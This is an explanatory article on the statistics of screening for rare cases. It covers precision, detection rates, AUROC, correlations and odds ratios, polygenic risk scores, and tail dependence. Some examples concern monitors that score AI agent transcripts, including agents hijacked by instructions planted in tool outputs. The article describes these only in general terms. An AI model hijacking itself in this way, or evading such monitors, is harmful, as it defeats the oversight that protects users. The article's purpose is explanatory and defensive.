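# Screening for rare, high-risk cases with weakly correlated measures

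## What a screening measure does and how its performance is described

Screening applies a quick measure to every member of a large group to find the few who need a closer look. Clinics screen women for breast cancer, employers screen applicants, security agencies screen their own staff, and companies that run AI systems now screen the records of what those systems do. The steps are much the same in each field. The screener gives every case a score, flags those at or above a threshold, and passes them on to a slower and more reliable examination. The score is the measure, and what the screener is looking for (a tumour, a spy, a dangerous action by an AI agent) is the outcome.

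*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a World Health Organization handbook, adopted a definition from a 1951 American conference, under which a screening test sorts apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. The test "is not intended to be diagnostic", and a doctor makes the diagnosis afterwards. Wilson and Jungner also saw an economic purpose in screening, since less highly trained staff can run the test and save doctors' time. Medical screening began with infectious diseases such as tuberculosis and syphilis and turned to chronic diseases as those receded. Psychologists faced the same sorting problem in selecting job applicants in the 1930s and in clinical testing in the 1950s.

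The same test can be used for both screening and diagnosis. According to AFMC's *Screening*, a chapter in a Canadian primer on public health, the difference is the person's risk before the test. People being screened have no symptoms and, as far as anyone knows, an average risk, while patients being diagnosed have symptoms or signs that indicate a higher risk. The BMJ's *Epidemiology for the uninitiated* gives the example of sputum cytology, the search for cancer cells in coughed-up mucus. A positive result is quite likely to be right in patients who cough up blood, but most positive results are false in people without symptoms because so few of them have lung cancer. Similarly, an engineer who opens an AI agent's transcript after a customer complains is doing diagnosis, while one who runs a scoring program over every transcript is screening.

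Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, describe the screening sequence for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. The defender scores the record of each finished session once and sends the session to an analyst if the score is at or above the threshold. This kind of screening finds hijacks but doesn't prevent them, because the session is already over.

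The score can be coarse. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports a check on 20,000 randomly sampled conversations with a mental-health chatbot, in which a language model judged conversations repeatedly. For half the sample, two psychologists reviewed any conversation that at least a quarter of the runs had flagged and the chatbot's own safety classifier had not, and a third psychologist settled disagreements. The score is the share of runs that flagged the conversation, and the threshold is a quarter.

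Screeners often cannot observe the outcome, or cannot observe it in time, so they have to score a proxy for it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often conversations with an AI assistant leave people with distorted beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. A chat record seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do, so the researchers rated 1.5 million conversations mainly for their potential to do such harm. The most common severe rating, for potential to distort beliefs, applied to fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

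### A worked example in counts

In an invented example, a company holds 100,000 transcripts of AI agents at work. The agent did something dangerous in 100 of them, and the other 99,900 are harmless. The company has a strong measure, A, and a weak one, B. It starts with A and sets the threshold so that 5% of the harmless transcripts score at or above it.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
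| Flagged | 91 | 4,995 | 5,086 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 94,905 | 94,914 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The bottom line gives the base rate, the share of all screened cases that have the outcome: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.

The measure flags 91 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, so its detection rate is 91%. Medical writers usually call this rate sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall or the true-positive rate. The measure also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless transcripts, which is the 5% false-positive rate the company chose. Each rate is calculated down a single column, within one kind of transcript, so neither would change if dangerous transcripts became ten times rarer but looked the same as before.

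For an analyst reviewing the flagged transcripts, the relevant figure is precision (in medicine, the positive predictive value), the share of those transcripts that are dangerous, which is read along a row of the table. Of the 5,086 flagged transcripts, 91 are dangerous, so precision is about 1.8%, or roughly 55 harmless transcripts for each dangerous one. Precision is easy to confuse with the detection rate because both start from the same 91 transcripts, but the detection rate divides them by the 100 dangerous transcripts, while precision divides them by the 5,086 flagged ones. Unlike the two column figures, precision falls as the outcome gets rarer.

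A precision of 1.8% is a large improvement on having no measure, even though it sounds low. An analyst who opened 5,086 transcripts at random would expect to find about 5 dangerous ones. The 5,086 flagged transcripts contain 91, about 18 times as many. This multiple is called the lift, which is how many times more common the outcome is among flagged cases than among all cases.

Overall accuracy, the share of all transcripts that fall on the correct side of the threshold, is nearly useless here. Measure A classifies 94,996 of the 100,000 transcripts correctly, or 95%, but a company that flagged nothing would classify about 99.9% correctly and find none of the dangerous cases.

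The 9 missed transcripts in the example are known only because the example is invented. A real company that examines only its flagged cases can fill in the top row of the table but not the row beneath it, which it needs to calculate its detection rate. It can estimate that row only by examining some unflagged cases too. For *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random, regardless of flags, to put an upper limit on the share of failures that had gone undetected.

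### Two bell curves and a threshold

The figure of 91 comes from a simple model, which assumes that the scores of the harmless transcripts form a bell curve (a normal distribution) and that the scores of the dangerous transcripts form a second bell curve of the same width with a higher mean. The separation, d, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. For measure A, d is 3, and the curves share only about 13% of their area. For measure B, d is 0.6, and they share about 76%.

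Textbooks draw both curves at the same height because each curve shows shares within its own group. If the curves were drawn in proportion to the number of transcripts, the harmless curve in this example would be 999 times the size of the dangerous one, so a thin slice of it can contain far more transcripts than nearly all of the dangerous curve.

The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and every transcript on or to the right of it gets a flag. We can calculate the share of each curve on either side of the line with the function Φ (phi), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve to the left of a point x standard deviations above its mean. Half the curve lies to the left of the mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% to the left of a point one standard deviation below it, so Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16.

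Let z be the position of the threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless mean. Then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z)

detection rate = Φ(d − z)

The first line is the share of the harmless curve to the right of the threshold, and the second is the same share of the dangerous curve. The dangerous mean lies d standard deviations above the harmless mean, and therefore d − z above the threshold. Because the curve is symmetrical, the share to the right of the threshold is Φ(d − z). If the threshold lies above the dangerous mean, d − z is negative and the detection rate is below one half.

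At a false-positive rate of 5%, z is 1.645. For measure A, d − z is then 1.355, and Φ(1.355) is 0.91. For measure B, d − z is −1.045, and Φ(−1.045) is 0.15. Each measure leaves 4,995 harmless transcripts to read at this threshold, but measure A flags 91 dangerous transcripts and measure B flags 15.

Sliding the threshold to the right removes false flags and loses true ones along with them:

| Threshold (z) | False-positive rate | Harmless flagged, of 99,900 | Dangerous flagged by A, of 100 | Dangerous flagged by B, of 100 |
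|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49,950 | almost 100 | 73 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 9,990 | 96 | 25 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 4,995 | 91 | 15 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 999 | 75 | 4 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 100 | 46 | fewer than 1 |

With A, the company can cut its false flags from 4,995 to 999 and still find three quarters of the dangerous transcripts. With B, the same cut would leave it finding only 4 of the 100. To find 91 of them with B, the company would have to move the threshold so far left that it also flagged about 77,000 harmless transcripts.

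One can also choose the detection rate first and accept the false-positive rate that follows. Abbasi and colleagues set their main threshold this way, so that it flagged 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. In the invented example, a threshold that catches 80 of the 100 dangerous transcripts produces about 1,500 false flags with measure A and about 59,500 with measure B. The best threshold depends on how serious a miss is, how serious a false flag is and how many cases the reviewers can read.

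### One number for all thresholds

Researchers compare measures without choosing a threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. *The ROC area under the curve (or mean ridit) as an effect-size* explains that this area, like an older statistic called the mean ridit, is the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

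In the bell-curve model the AUROC follows from the separation alone:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

If one dangerous and one harmless transcript are drawn at random, the dangerous one scores higher by d on average. The two scores are independent and each has variance 1, so their difference has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The dangerous transcript therefore scores higher with probability Φ(d/√2), which is the AUROC. This is 0.98 for measure A and 0.66 for measure B. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, tabulates the conversion from AUROC to d, so a reader can recover d from a paper that reports only an AUROC.

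In the first table, an AUROC of 0.98 is compatible with a precision of 1.8% because the AUROC compares one dangerous transcript with one harmless transcript, as if the two were equally common. The AUROC also includes performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as the one that flags half of all harmless transcripts.

Real measures perform anywhere between A and B, and some perform worse than B. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, applied the bell-curve model to 926 polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants on the risk of a disease. At a 5% false-positive rate, the median detection rate was 11%. For coronary artery disease, the separation was 0.48 and the detection rate was 12%, which fell to 3% at a stricter threshold with 1% false positives. Hingorani (2025),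 in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, offers a rough scale for the detection rate at 5% false positives. A test that detects 5% is useless, because flagging one person in twenty at random would do as well. A test that detects 15% is poor, and one that detects 80%, which takes a separation of 2.5, is good. Measure B detects almost exactly the 15% he rates as poor, and measure A detects more than the 80% he rates as good.

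The model assumes that scores follow two bell curves of equal spread. Hingorani reports that polygenic scores do, and Salgado repeats the view that equal spread is a reasonable assumption in much of the life and social sciences. There is less reason to expect this of scores from AI monitors. In one version of a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues ran, the score was the number of steps in the session that a language model had flagged. Such a count takes only a few whole values and need not follow a bell curve. Dangerous transcripts may also come in two kinds, some blatant and some well hidden, which would give their curve two peaks. Departures from the model cause the largest errors at strict thresholds. The row for z = 3.09 depends on the shape of the top thousandth of the harmless scores, and a test set of a few hundred harmless transcripts contains almost no information about that shape.

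Another way to describe a measure is by its correlation with the outcome, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely the two follow a straight line. For a yes-or-no outcome, dangerous is coded as 1 and harmless as 0. Much of the argument over screening starts from a correlation, or some other sign of association, that is real but small. Wald, Hackshaw and Frost (1999) argued in *When can a risk factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?* that a risk factor must be very strongly associated with a disorder to be worth screening on, and that few people recognised this. Measure B supports their view in one respect, since at a 5% false-positive rate it misses 85 of the 100 dangerous transcripts. But the transcripts it flags are still about three times as likely to be dangerous as a transcript picked at random, so a company with nothing better might reasonably want to read them first.

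## Why correlations and odds ratios misstate how well a measure detects rare cases

At a 5% false-positive rate, measure A finds 91 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, yet its correlation with danger is only about 0.09. Someone who saw only the correlation might well discard the measure. Wald and his colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, which is overrating a measure because its odds ratio is high. A risk factor can multiply the odds of a disease by five from one end of its range to the other and still miss six in seven of the people who develop the disease.

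### How a rare outcome lowers the correlation

When the outcome is a plain yes or no, and the scores have the same spread in both groups, the correlation depends only on the separation d and the base rate p:

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The variance of the 0-or-1 outcome is p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when half of all cases have the outcome, and it shrinks towards zero as the outcome gets rarer. The second term under the root is the reciprocal of this variance, so it is 4 at a base rate of 50% and 1,001 at a base rate of 0.1%. At the 0.1% base rate, measure A has a d² of 9 and an r of 3/√1,010, or 0.09. Measure B has an r of 0.6/√1,001.4, or 0.02. When the outcome is this rare, d² adds little to the sum under the root and r is close to d√p, so an outcome a hundred times rarer has a correlation about ten times smaller.

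| Base rate | r for measure A | r for measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.006 |

In every row, A detects 91% of dangerous transcripts at a 5% false-positive rate and B detects 15%.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the outcome. For measure A at a base rate of 0.1%, that share is only 0.9%, because nearly all the variation is among the 99,900 harmless transcripts. The 100 dangerous ones are too few to add much, even if they score very differently. To reach a correlation of 0.3, which psychologists conventionally call medium, the mean scores of the dangerous and harmless transcripts would have to be about 10 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the two means would then almost certainly sort all 100,000 transcripts without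 an error.

Correlations from studies with different base rates are therefore not comparable. Measure A has an r of 0.83 on a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless transcripts, but only 0.09 on live traffic. Measure B has an r of 0.29 on the balanced test set, so a reader who compared that figure with measure A's 0.09 on live traffic would choose B, the worse measure.

The remedy is to turn the correlation back into a separation, using the base rate of the study that reported it:

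d = r / √(p(1 − p)(1 − r²))

A correlation of 0.1 can correspond to very different detection rates, depending on how common the outcome was in the study. If half the cases had the outcome, d is 0.2 and the measure detects 7% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, barely better than the 5% that random flagging would detect. If 1% had it, d is 1.0 and the measure detects 26% at the same false-positive rate. If 0.1% had it, d is 3.2 and the measure detects 94%.

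Familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder that raises LDL cholesterol from birth, is a real case. *Modelling a two-stage adult population screen for autosomal dominant familial hypercholesterolaemia* puts its frequency at 347 in 100,000 adults. An LDL threshold of 5.0 mmol/L finds 35% of the people with the disorder at a 7% false-positive rate, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.1. The correlation between LDL level and having the disorder is then only about 0.06, although high LDL is the disorder's main sign. (At a threshold of 4.0 the test finds 65% with 35% false positives, which implies a separation nearer 0.8, so two bell curves of equal width fit these data only roughly.)

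### Selected samples and noisy measurements

Rarity can lower a correlation, and so can range restriction, which occurs when researchers can study a measure only in people already selected on it or on something related to it. Suppose an employer tests all applicants and hires the top quarter. A year later, the correlation between test scores and job ratings among those hired is 0.20. Only the people hired have ratings, and they all scored well, so the data leave out much of the range over which the test might have distinguished good workers from bad ones.

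The standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If scores follow a bell curve, hiring the top quarter of applicants roughly halves the spread, so u is about 2. The corrected correlation is 0.40/√(1 − 0.04 + 0.16), or 0.38, nearly double the observed 0.20.

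This correction assumes that the employer selected on the test score alone, and that job performance rises in a straight line with the score, with the same scatter around the line at every level. The employer cannot check the second assumption at score levels where it hired nobody, because it has no performance records for them. If it chose people by interview or school grades instead, and those correlate with test scores, it needs a different formula and data on the interviews or grades.

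The straight-line assumption can fail badly for a rare yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the company removes the 5,086 transcripts that measure A flags, and a researcher then studies measure A on the remaining 94,914, of which 9 are dangerous. The correlation in this remaining group is about 0.014. The removal shrinks the spread of scores by only about a tenth, so the standard correction raises the estimate to just 0.015, while the true correlation across all transcripts is 0.094. Most of the rise in risk occurs above the threshold, among the transcripts the company removed, and a straight line fitted to the rest cannot recover it. It would be better to score a random sample of all transcripts before anyone acts on the flags.

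Selection can also raise a correlation. A test set made of blatant attacks and ordinary office work leaves out the ambiguous sessions in between, so the measure separates the two groups better there than it will in use.

The third cause of a low correlation is unreliable measurement. If researchers measured the same people twice, some of the differences between them would disappear or reverse. The share of the variance in scores that does repeat is the reliability, and random error reduces the correlation by a known amount:

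observed r = true r × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the outcome)

A single cholesterol reading, for instance, is an imperfect guide to a person's usual level. In *Systematic underestimation of association between serum cholesterol concentration and ischaemic heart disease*, Law, Wald and colleagues (1994) studied 21,515 men, of whom 538 died of heart disease, and compared two readings taken on average three years apart in 5,696 men. They concluded that observational studies underestimate the association.

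A correction of this kind is right for someone asking whether cholesterol causes heart disease, but it is less useful to a clinic, which has only the noisy reading. Noise in a measure causes it to miss cases, whereas a low base rate or a restricted sample only makes it look worse than it is. Suppose that half the variance of measure B's scores within each group is random, as might happen if a language model gave the same transcript a different suspicion score on each run. If the company averaged enough runs to remove the noise, the separation would rise from 0.6 to 0.85 and the detection rate at 5% false positives from 15% to 21%. That gain is worthwhile, but the company would have to pay for the extra runs, because correcting the correlation on paper doesn't improve detection.

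Errors in the outcome distort the evaluation but not the screening, and the distortion is greatest when the outcome is rare. If reviewers label all 100 dangerous transcripts correctly but mislabel one harmless transcript in a thousand, about 200 transcripts are labelled dangerous, and half of them are harmless. Measure A still flags 91 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, but it flags only 5 of the mislabelled ones, so its detection rate appears to be 48% and its correlation falls from 0.09 to 0.07.

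### Odds ratios between the top and bottom fifths

For rare diseases, epidemiologists usually report odds ratios rather than correlations. The odds of an outcome are the number of people with it divided by the number without it, so a risk of 5% is odds of 1:19. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't shrink as the outcome gets rarer, but it depends heavily on which two groups the researcher compares.

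Researchers often compare the top fifth of a risk factor with the bottom fifth. Dividing the harmless transcripts into fifths by their score on measure B puts 19,980 in each. The score range of the top fifth also contains 40 of the dangerous transcripts, and that of the bottom fifth contains 7 or 8. The odds ratio is about 5.4, which would make measure B a strong risk factor by the standards of most medical research. But the comparison leaves out the other 52 dangerous transcripts, which have scores in the middle three fifths. Even the top fifth has only about twice the average risk. The odds ratio is so high because it compares the top fifth with the lowest-risk fifth.

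Wald and colleagues set out this problem in 1999. Researchers looking for the causes of a disease compare the two ends of the distribution, and for that purpose the comparison works well. The trouble starts when someone proposes the same risk factor as a test. In a passage that Noble and Bourret (2026), in *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse*, reproduce at length, Wald and colleagues wrote that even relative odds of 200 between the highest and lowest fifths give a detection rate of no more than about 56% at 5% false positives. They assumed two bell curves of similar spread, and the same assumption yields the rest of the conversion:

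| Odds ratio, top fifth against bottom fifth | Separation (d) | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 20% |
| 50 | 1.36 | 39% |
| 200 | 1.80 | 56% |
| about 2,300 | 2.5 | 80% |
| about 16,000 | 3.0 | 91% |

The last row is measure A. Noble and Bourret consider a ratio above 2,000 practically impossible to find in clinical medicine. That may be true of risk factors, which act years before a disease appears and alongside many other influences, but the same limit doesn't apply to a test that detects the disease itself or to a monitor that reads what an AI agent did.

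Wald and colleagues used serum cholesterol as an example, counting it among the risk factors that people had needlessly proposed as screening tests. Hingorani and colleagues make the same point about LDL cholesterol and blood pressure, both of which cause heart disease but predict it poorly. A cause that slightly raises nearly everyone's risk produces most of its cases among people with ordinary levels, because there are so many of them. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox. It is a reason to lower cholesterol across a whole population, and it also explains why selecting the people with the highest readings finds so few of the future patients.

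The same gap appears when the measure gives a yes-or-no result. *Limitations of the Odds Ratio* (2004) calls a marker with an odds ratio of 3 a very poor classification tool. It cites oestrogen replacement therapy as an example of a ratio near 3. Doctors regard that therapy as a strong risk factor for cancer of the womb lining. If a marker with an odds ratio of 3 is positive in 10% of people without the disease, their odds of a positive result are 1:9. The odds among people with the disease are three times as high, or 3:9, so the marker finds 25% of them. To find 80% at the same false-positive rate, it would need an odds ratio of 36.

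An author can also get a larger odds ratio from the same measure by comparing smaller groups that are further apart. For polygenic scores for coronary artery disease, Hingorani and colleagues calculate an odds ratio of 13 between the top and bottom 1% of scores, 7 between the top and bottom 5%, 5 for the top and bottom 10%, 4 for 20% and 3 for 25%. All five odds ratios come from the same pair of bell curves, with the same detection rate of 12%.

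### The dispute over polygenic risk scores

The sharpest recent dispute over these figures is about polygenic scores. Proponents focus on the people with the highest scores, whose risk is several times everyone else's. In the title of a 2018 paper in *Nature Genetics*, Khera and colleagues claimed that such scores identify people with "risk equivalent to monogenic mutations", meaning mutations in a single gene that are enough to cause disease. For heart disease, the usual comparison is familial hypercholesterolaemia. If the claim holds, a cheap DNA test could find people in as much danger as patients whom doctors already treat.

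The critics respond with detection rates. In the 2023 analysis the median was 11%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 8% to 18%. At age 50, the average odds of developing coronary artery disease within ten years are 1:19. People in the top 2.5% of polygenic scores have substantially higher odds, 1:7, but they make up only 7% of those who will develop the disease. For breast cancer, the average odds are 1:41 and the odds in the top 2.5% are 1:19, and that group contains 6% of the cases.

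The two sides mostly agree about the data. Hingorani, the most outspoken of the critics, accepts that people in the top 5% of a 2023 heart disease score have three times the risk of the rest. A short calculation turns that into a detection rate. If a share q of the population has k times the risk of everyone else, then

share of cases in the high-risk group = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

With k = 3 and q = 0.05, this is 0.15/1.10, or 14%, which matches the detection rate Hingorani gives for the same score. So "three times the risk" and "misses 86% of patients" describe the same result. For the top 5% to contain 80% of the cases, their risk would have to be 76 times everyone else's.

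Proponents want to know how much danger a person with a high score is in, while critics want to know how many of the people who will fall ill the score would find. A score can be useful for estimating a person's risk and still find few of the people who will fall ill, but papers in this field have often presented evidence of the first as if it also established how well the score detects cases. According to Hingorani, they almost never report detection and false-positive rates. The 2023 heart disease score drew on more than 269,000 cases, and its developers described it as a significant improvement on their 2018 score. Hingorani calculated that the detection rate had gone from 11% to 14%.

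Hingorani also objects to how researchers plot their results. One company's chart of breast cancer incidence showed three well-separated curves, for women in the top 3% of scores, the middle 20% and the bottom 3%. It left out the other 74% of women. He estimates that 10% of breast cancers occur in the top 3%, while 53% occur in women who score between the middle group and the top 3%, none of whom appear on the chart.

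Some of his criticism addresses the proponents' own question. He argues that the comparison with familial hypercholesterolaemia holds only for carriers who have passed 60 without heart disease, because carriers up to age 50 have about 15 times the usual risk. He also cites a study that tested 46 heart disease scores on 170,000 people and found that the same person could be at the 5th or the 95th percentile depending on the score used. That matters a good deal to anyone told they are in the top 5%, even if the scores perform about equally well across the whole group.

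The critics' general verdict has exceptions. About 11% of the AUROC values in the 2023 analysis were above 0.8. A score with an AUROC of 0.8 detects 32% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. Most of the values above 0.8 came from a few autoimmune diseases in which variants in a single region of the genome have large effects.

A score with a low detection rate may still be useful. Hingorani and colleagues allow that singling out a small high-risk group might make sense when the treatment is costly, scarce or harmful. For heart disease they think it makes little sense, because statins are cheap and safe enough to offer widely. The better argument against polygenic scores comes from comparing them with the alternatives. Of the roughly 7,500 breast cancers that arise each year among British women aged 40 to 49, about 2,800 would fall in the top fifth by polygenic score. Screening that fifth by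 mammography would avert an estimated 102 deaths a year. But Hingorani points out that screening the oldest fifth instead, which amounts to starting at 48 rather than 50, would avert about as many without DNA tests for 4 million women. His conclusion that polygenic scores have no value in prevention depends on having a substitute as simple as age.

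## How risk rises at the extreme of a weakly correlated measure

So far, each case has either had the outcome or not, but many outcomes vary in degree. A fraud may cost ten pounds or ten million, and a jobseeker may be out of work for a week or three years. For these outcomes, "high risk" means a raised chance of being among the worst cases, say the worst 1% or 0.1%. A measure that correlates at 0.3 with such an outcome accounts for only 9% of its variation, yet a very high score can multiply the chance of an extreme outcome many times over. That chance starts so low, however, that most very high scorers still do not have an extreme outcome.

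### Risk at a given score

Suppose both the measure and the outcome are expressed in standard deviations from their means, and higher outcomes are worse. The simplest model of two correlated quantities, the bivariate normal, builds the outcome from one part that follows the score and another that has nothing to do with it:

outcome = r × score + √(1 − r²) × everything else

"Everything else" follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two weights give the outcome a variance of r² + (1 − r²), which is 1, and a correlation of r with the score. Among cases with score x, then, outcomes follow a bell curve with mean rx and standard deviation √(1 − r²). The share of them above a cut-off t is

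P(outcome above t, given score x) = 1 − Φ((t − rx)/√(1 − r²))

With r = 0.3, the standard deviation of this curve is 0.954. The worst 1% of outcomes lie above t = 2.33. For a case with an average score, that cut-off is 2.33/0.954 = 2.44 of the curve's standard deviations above the expected outcome, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.74%. For a case that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean, the expected outcome is 0.9, so the cut-off is 1.50 of the curve's standard deviations above it, and the chance is 6.7%, about nine times higher.

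| High risk means | Average score | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Risk at 3 ÷ risk at average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 9.0% | 15% | 24% | 34% | 4 |
| Worst 1% | 0.74% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 9 |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.17% | 0.45% | 1.1% | 18 |
| Worst 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.017% | 0.054% | 0.16% | 32 |

As the outcome gets more extreme, the relative risk grows and the absolute risk falls. In every row, a rise in score from average to 3 brings the cut-off 0.94 standard deviations closer. Because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre, the same shift multiplies the risk of a more extreme outcome by more. Cases that score 3 have 18 times the average scorer's risk of a one-in-a-thousand outcome, but 99% of them won't have it.

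Of 100,000 cases, only about 135 score more than three standard deviations above the mean. About 11 of those are among the 1,000 cases with the worst outcomes, compared with one or two in a random draw of 135. Nearly 600 of the worst 1,000 score less than one standard deviation above the mean.

### Why the top scorer is seldom the worst case

*Why the tails come apart* (2014), a widely read blog post, gives everyday examples of this pattern. Height helps in basketball, yet many thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and don't play professionally. The fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best of their time. The post's general explanation doesn't depend on hidden drawbacks, such as very tall players being less agile, though it accepts that these are common, and they could also explain each case.

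Part of the explanation is geometric. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities forms an ellipse. Because an ellipse has no corner at the top right, its highest point is not its rightmost point.

The other part of the explanation is that fewer people are at the extreme than just below it. In the post's toy model, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and equally important. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above it. The most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person will probably come from the larger group, even though the more intelligent group is richer on average.

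For a measure with r = 0.3, the highest of 100,000 scores will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The expected outcome for that case is 0.3 × 4.4, or 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is around the 90th percentile. (The post multiplies by R², the square of the correlation, but the correct multiplier is r.) The case's chance of being among the worst 1% is about 15%. No other case has a higher chance, so a reviewer with time for only one should open it.

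*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page of statistical notes, includes simulations of how often the case with the highest score also has the highest outcome. At r = 0.25, this happens in 58% of samples of two, 18% of samples of ten and 11% of samples of twenty. For the chance to reach 50%, the correlation must be 0.78 with ten cases and 0.91 with a hundred. The page describes the probability as approaching 1/n, the rate for two unrelated quantities. In its own simulations, however, the probability rises relative to 1/n as the sample grows, from 1.2 times that rate with two cases to 2.2 times with twenty, even as the absolute chance falls. The page also correctly notes that when different cases have the highest score and the highest outcome, this is no evidence that the measure is irrelevant, since with enough cases it will happen at any correlation below 1.

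A comment below the post describes a related problem. If we keep only cases that are high on some mixture of the two quantities, in the top right corner of the plot, the correlation among them can be negative. An investigator whose files contain only cases noticed because of a high score or a bad outcome could wrongly conclude that high scores indicate safety.

### Selecting a fixed share

Reviewers usually select everyone above a threshold, often set by their capacity, rather than people with one exact score. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell of Western Electric calculated the results of this kind of selection in hiring, where the "outcome" is a satisfactory employee. In the 1930s psychologists commonly judged a test by its "efficiency", 1 − √(1 − r²), the proportion by which it reduces the error in predicting one person's performance. By that standard, a correlation of 0.5 is only 13% as good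 as a perfect one, and a correlation of 0.2 is 2% as good. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, argued that this standard had made people needlessly pessimistic, because an employer only needs to choose a group with more good workers in it, not predict each person's performance.

Their main example has a correlation of 0.5 and a workforce in which half the workers are satisfactory. If the employer hires the top 30% of applicants by test score, 74% of those hired will be satisfactory. If it hires only the top 10%, 84% will be. Being more selective can make up for a weak test, since hiring the top 20% with this test gives slightly better results than hiring the top 65% with a perfect one.

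Taylor and Russell computed eleven tables of such figures from the bivariate normal model. The one for an outcome that 5% of people have comes closest to screening for rare dangers. These entries give the precision:

| Correlation | Top 5% selected | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 14% | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 24% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| 0.70 | 39% | 29% | 20% | 10% |
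| 1.00 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

At r = 0.3, selecting the top 5% nearly triples the share of cases with the outcome, from 5% to 14%. An employer might be pleased with that improvement, but a security officer who has to investigate everyone selected would be investigating people without the outcome 86% of the time. The officer would also miss 86% of the people he was looking for, because the group selected is the same size as the group with the outcome.

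The tables stop at 5%, but the same model extends to rarer outcomes. If a company flags the top 1% of scores to find the worst 1% of outcomes, a correlation of 0.3 gives a precision of 5.6%.

### Tail dependence

All these figures rest on the bivariate normal model, which makes a strong assumption about extremes that is hard to see in a correlation. Take the cases in the top 10% by score and ask how many are also in the top 10% by outcome, then do the same for the top 5%, the top 1% and so on. In the normal model with r = 0.3, the shares are as follows:

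| Top share of both | Chance that a top scorer is also in the top share by outcome | Multiple of the chance if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2 |
| 5% | 14% | 3 |
| 1% | 5.6% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 40 |

The middle column falls towards zero as the top share shrinks. Its limit, as the share approaches zero, is called the coefficient of tail dependence. Two quantities are tail-independent if this limit is zero and tail-dependent if it is above zero. Two normally distributed quantities are tail-independent at every correlation below 1, a result usually credited to Sibuya (1960), *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*. The word "independent" is misleading because it describes only the limit. The right-hand column shows that a high score is still informative at any threshold one could use in practice.

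Other models with the same correlation keep the extremes together. The best known is the Student t model, which has a parameter ν (nu) that makes extreme values more common the smaller it is. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives its coefficient as

2 × T((−1) × √((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r)))

where T plays the part of Φ for a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r = 0.3 and ν = 4, this comes to 16%. Among 100,000 cases, the 100 highest scorers would then include at least 16 of the 100 worst outcomes, where the normal model predicts one or two.

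*Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) explains that this can happen with share prices because all shares have a common volatility, the size of their typical daily moves. If one share makes an enormous gain, volatility is probably high that day, so enormous moves in other shares are also more likely. In fraud screening, transaction size might act in the same way, if large transactions tend to produce both high suspicion scores and large losses.

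A second mechanism, closer to how a screening measure is meant to work, applies when the score is the outcome multiplied by a constant, plus unrelated noise. According to *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, the coefficient is zero if the outcome follows a bell curve. It is 1 if the outcome and the noise both follow Student t distributions and extreme values are more common in the outcome, because the noise then becomes negligible among the highest scores. So if a few cases are far worse than the rest and the noise is rarely extreme, the top of the list can be much more reliable than the overall correlation suggests. If extreme values are more common in the noise, most of the cases at the top will be there because of measurement error.

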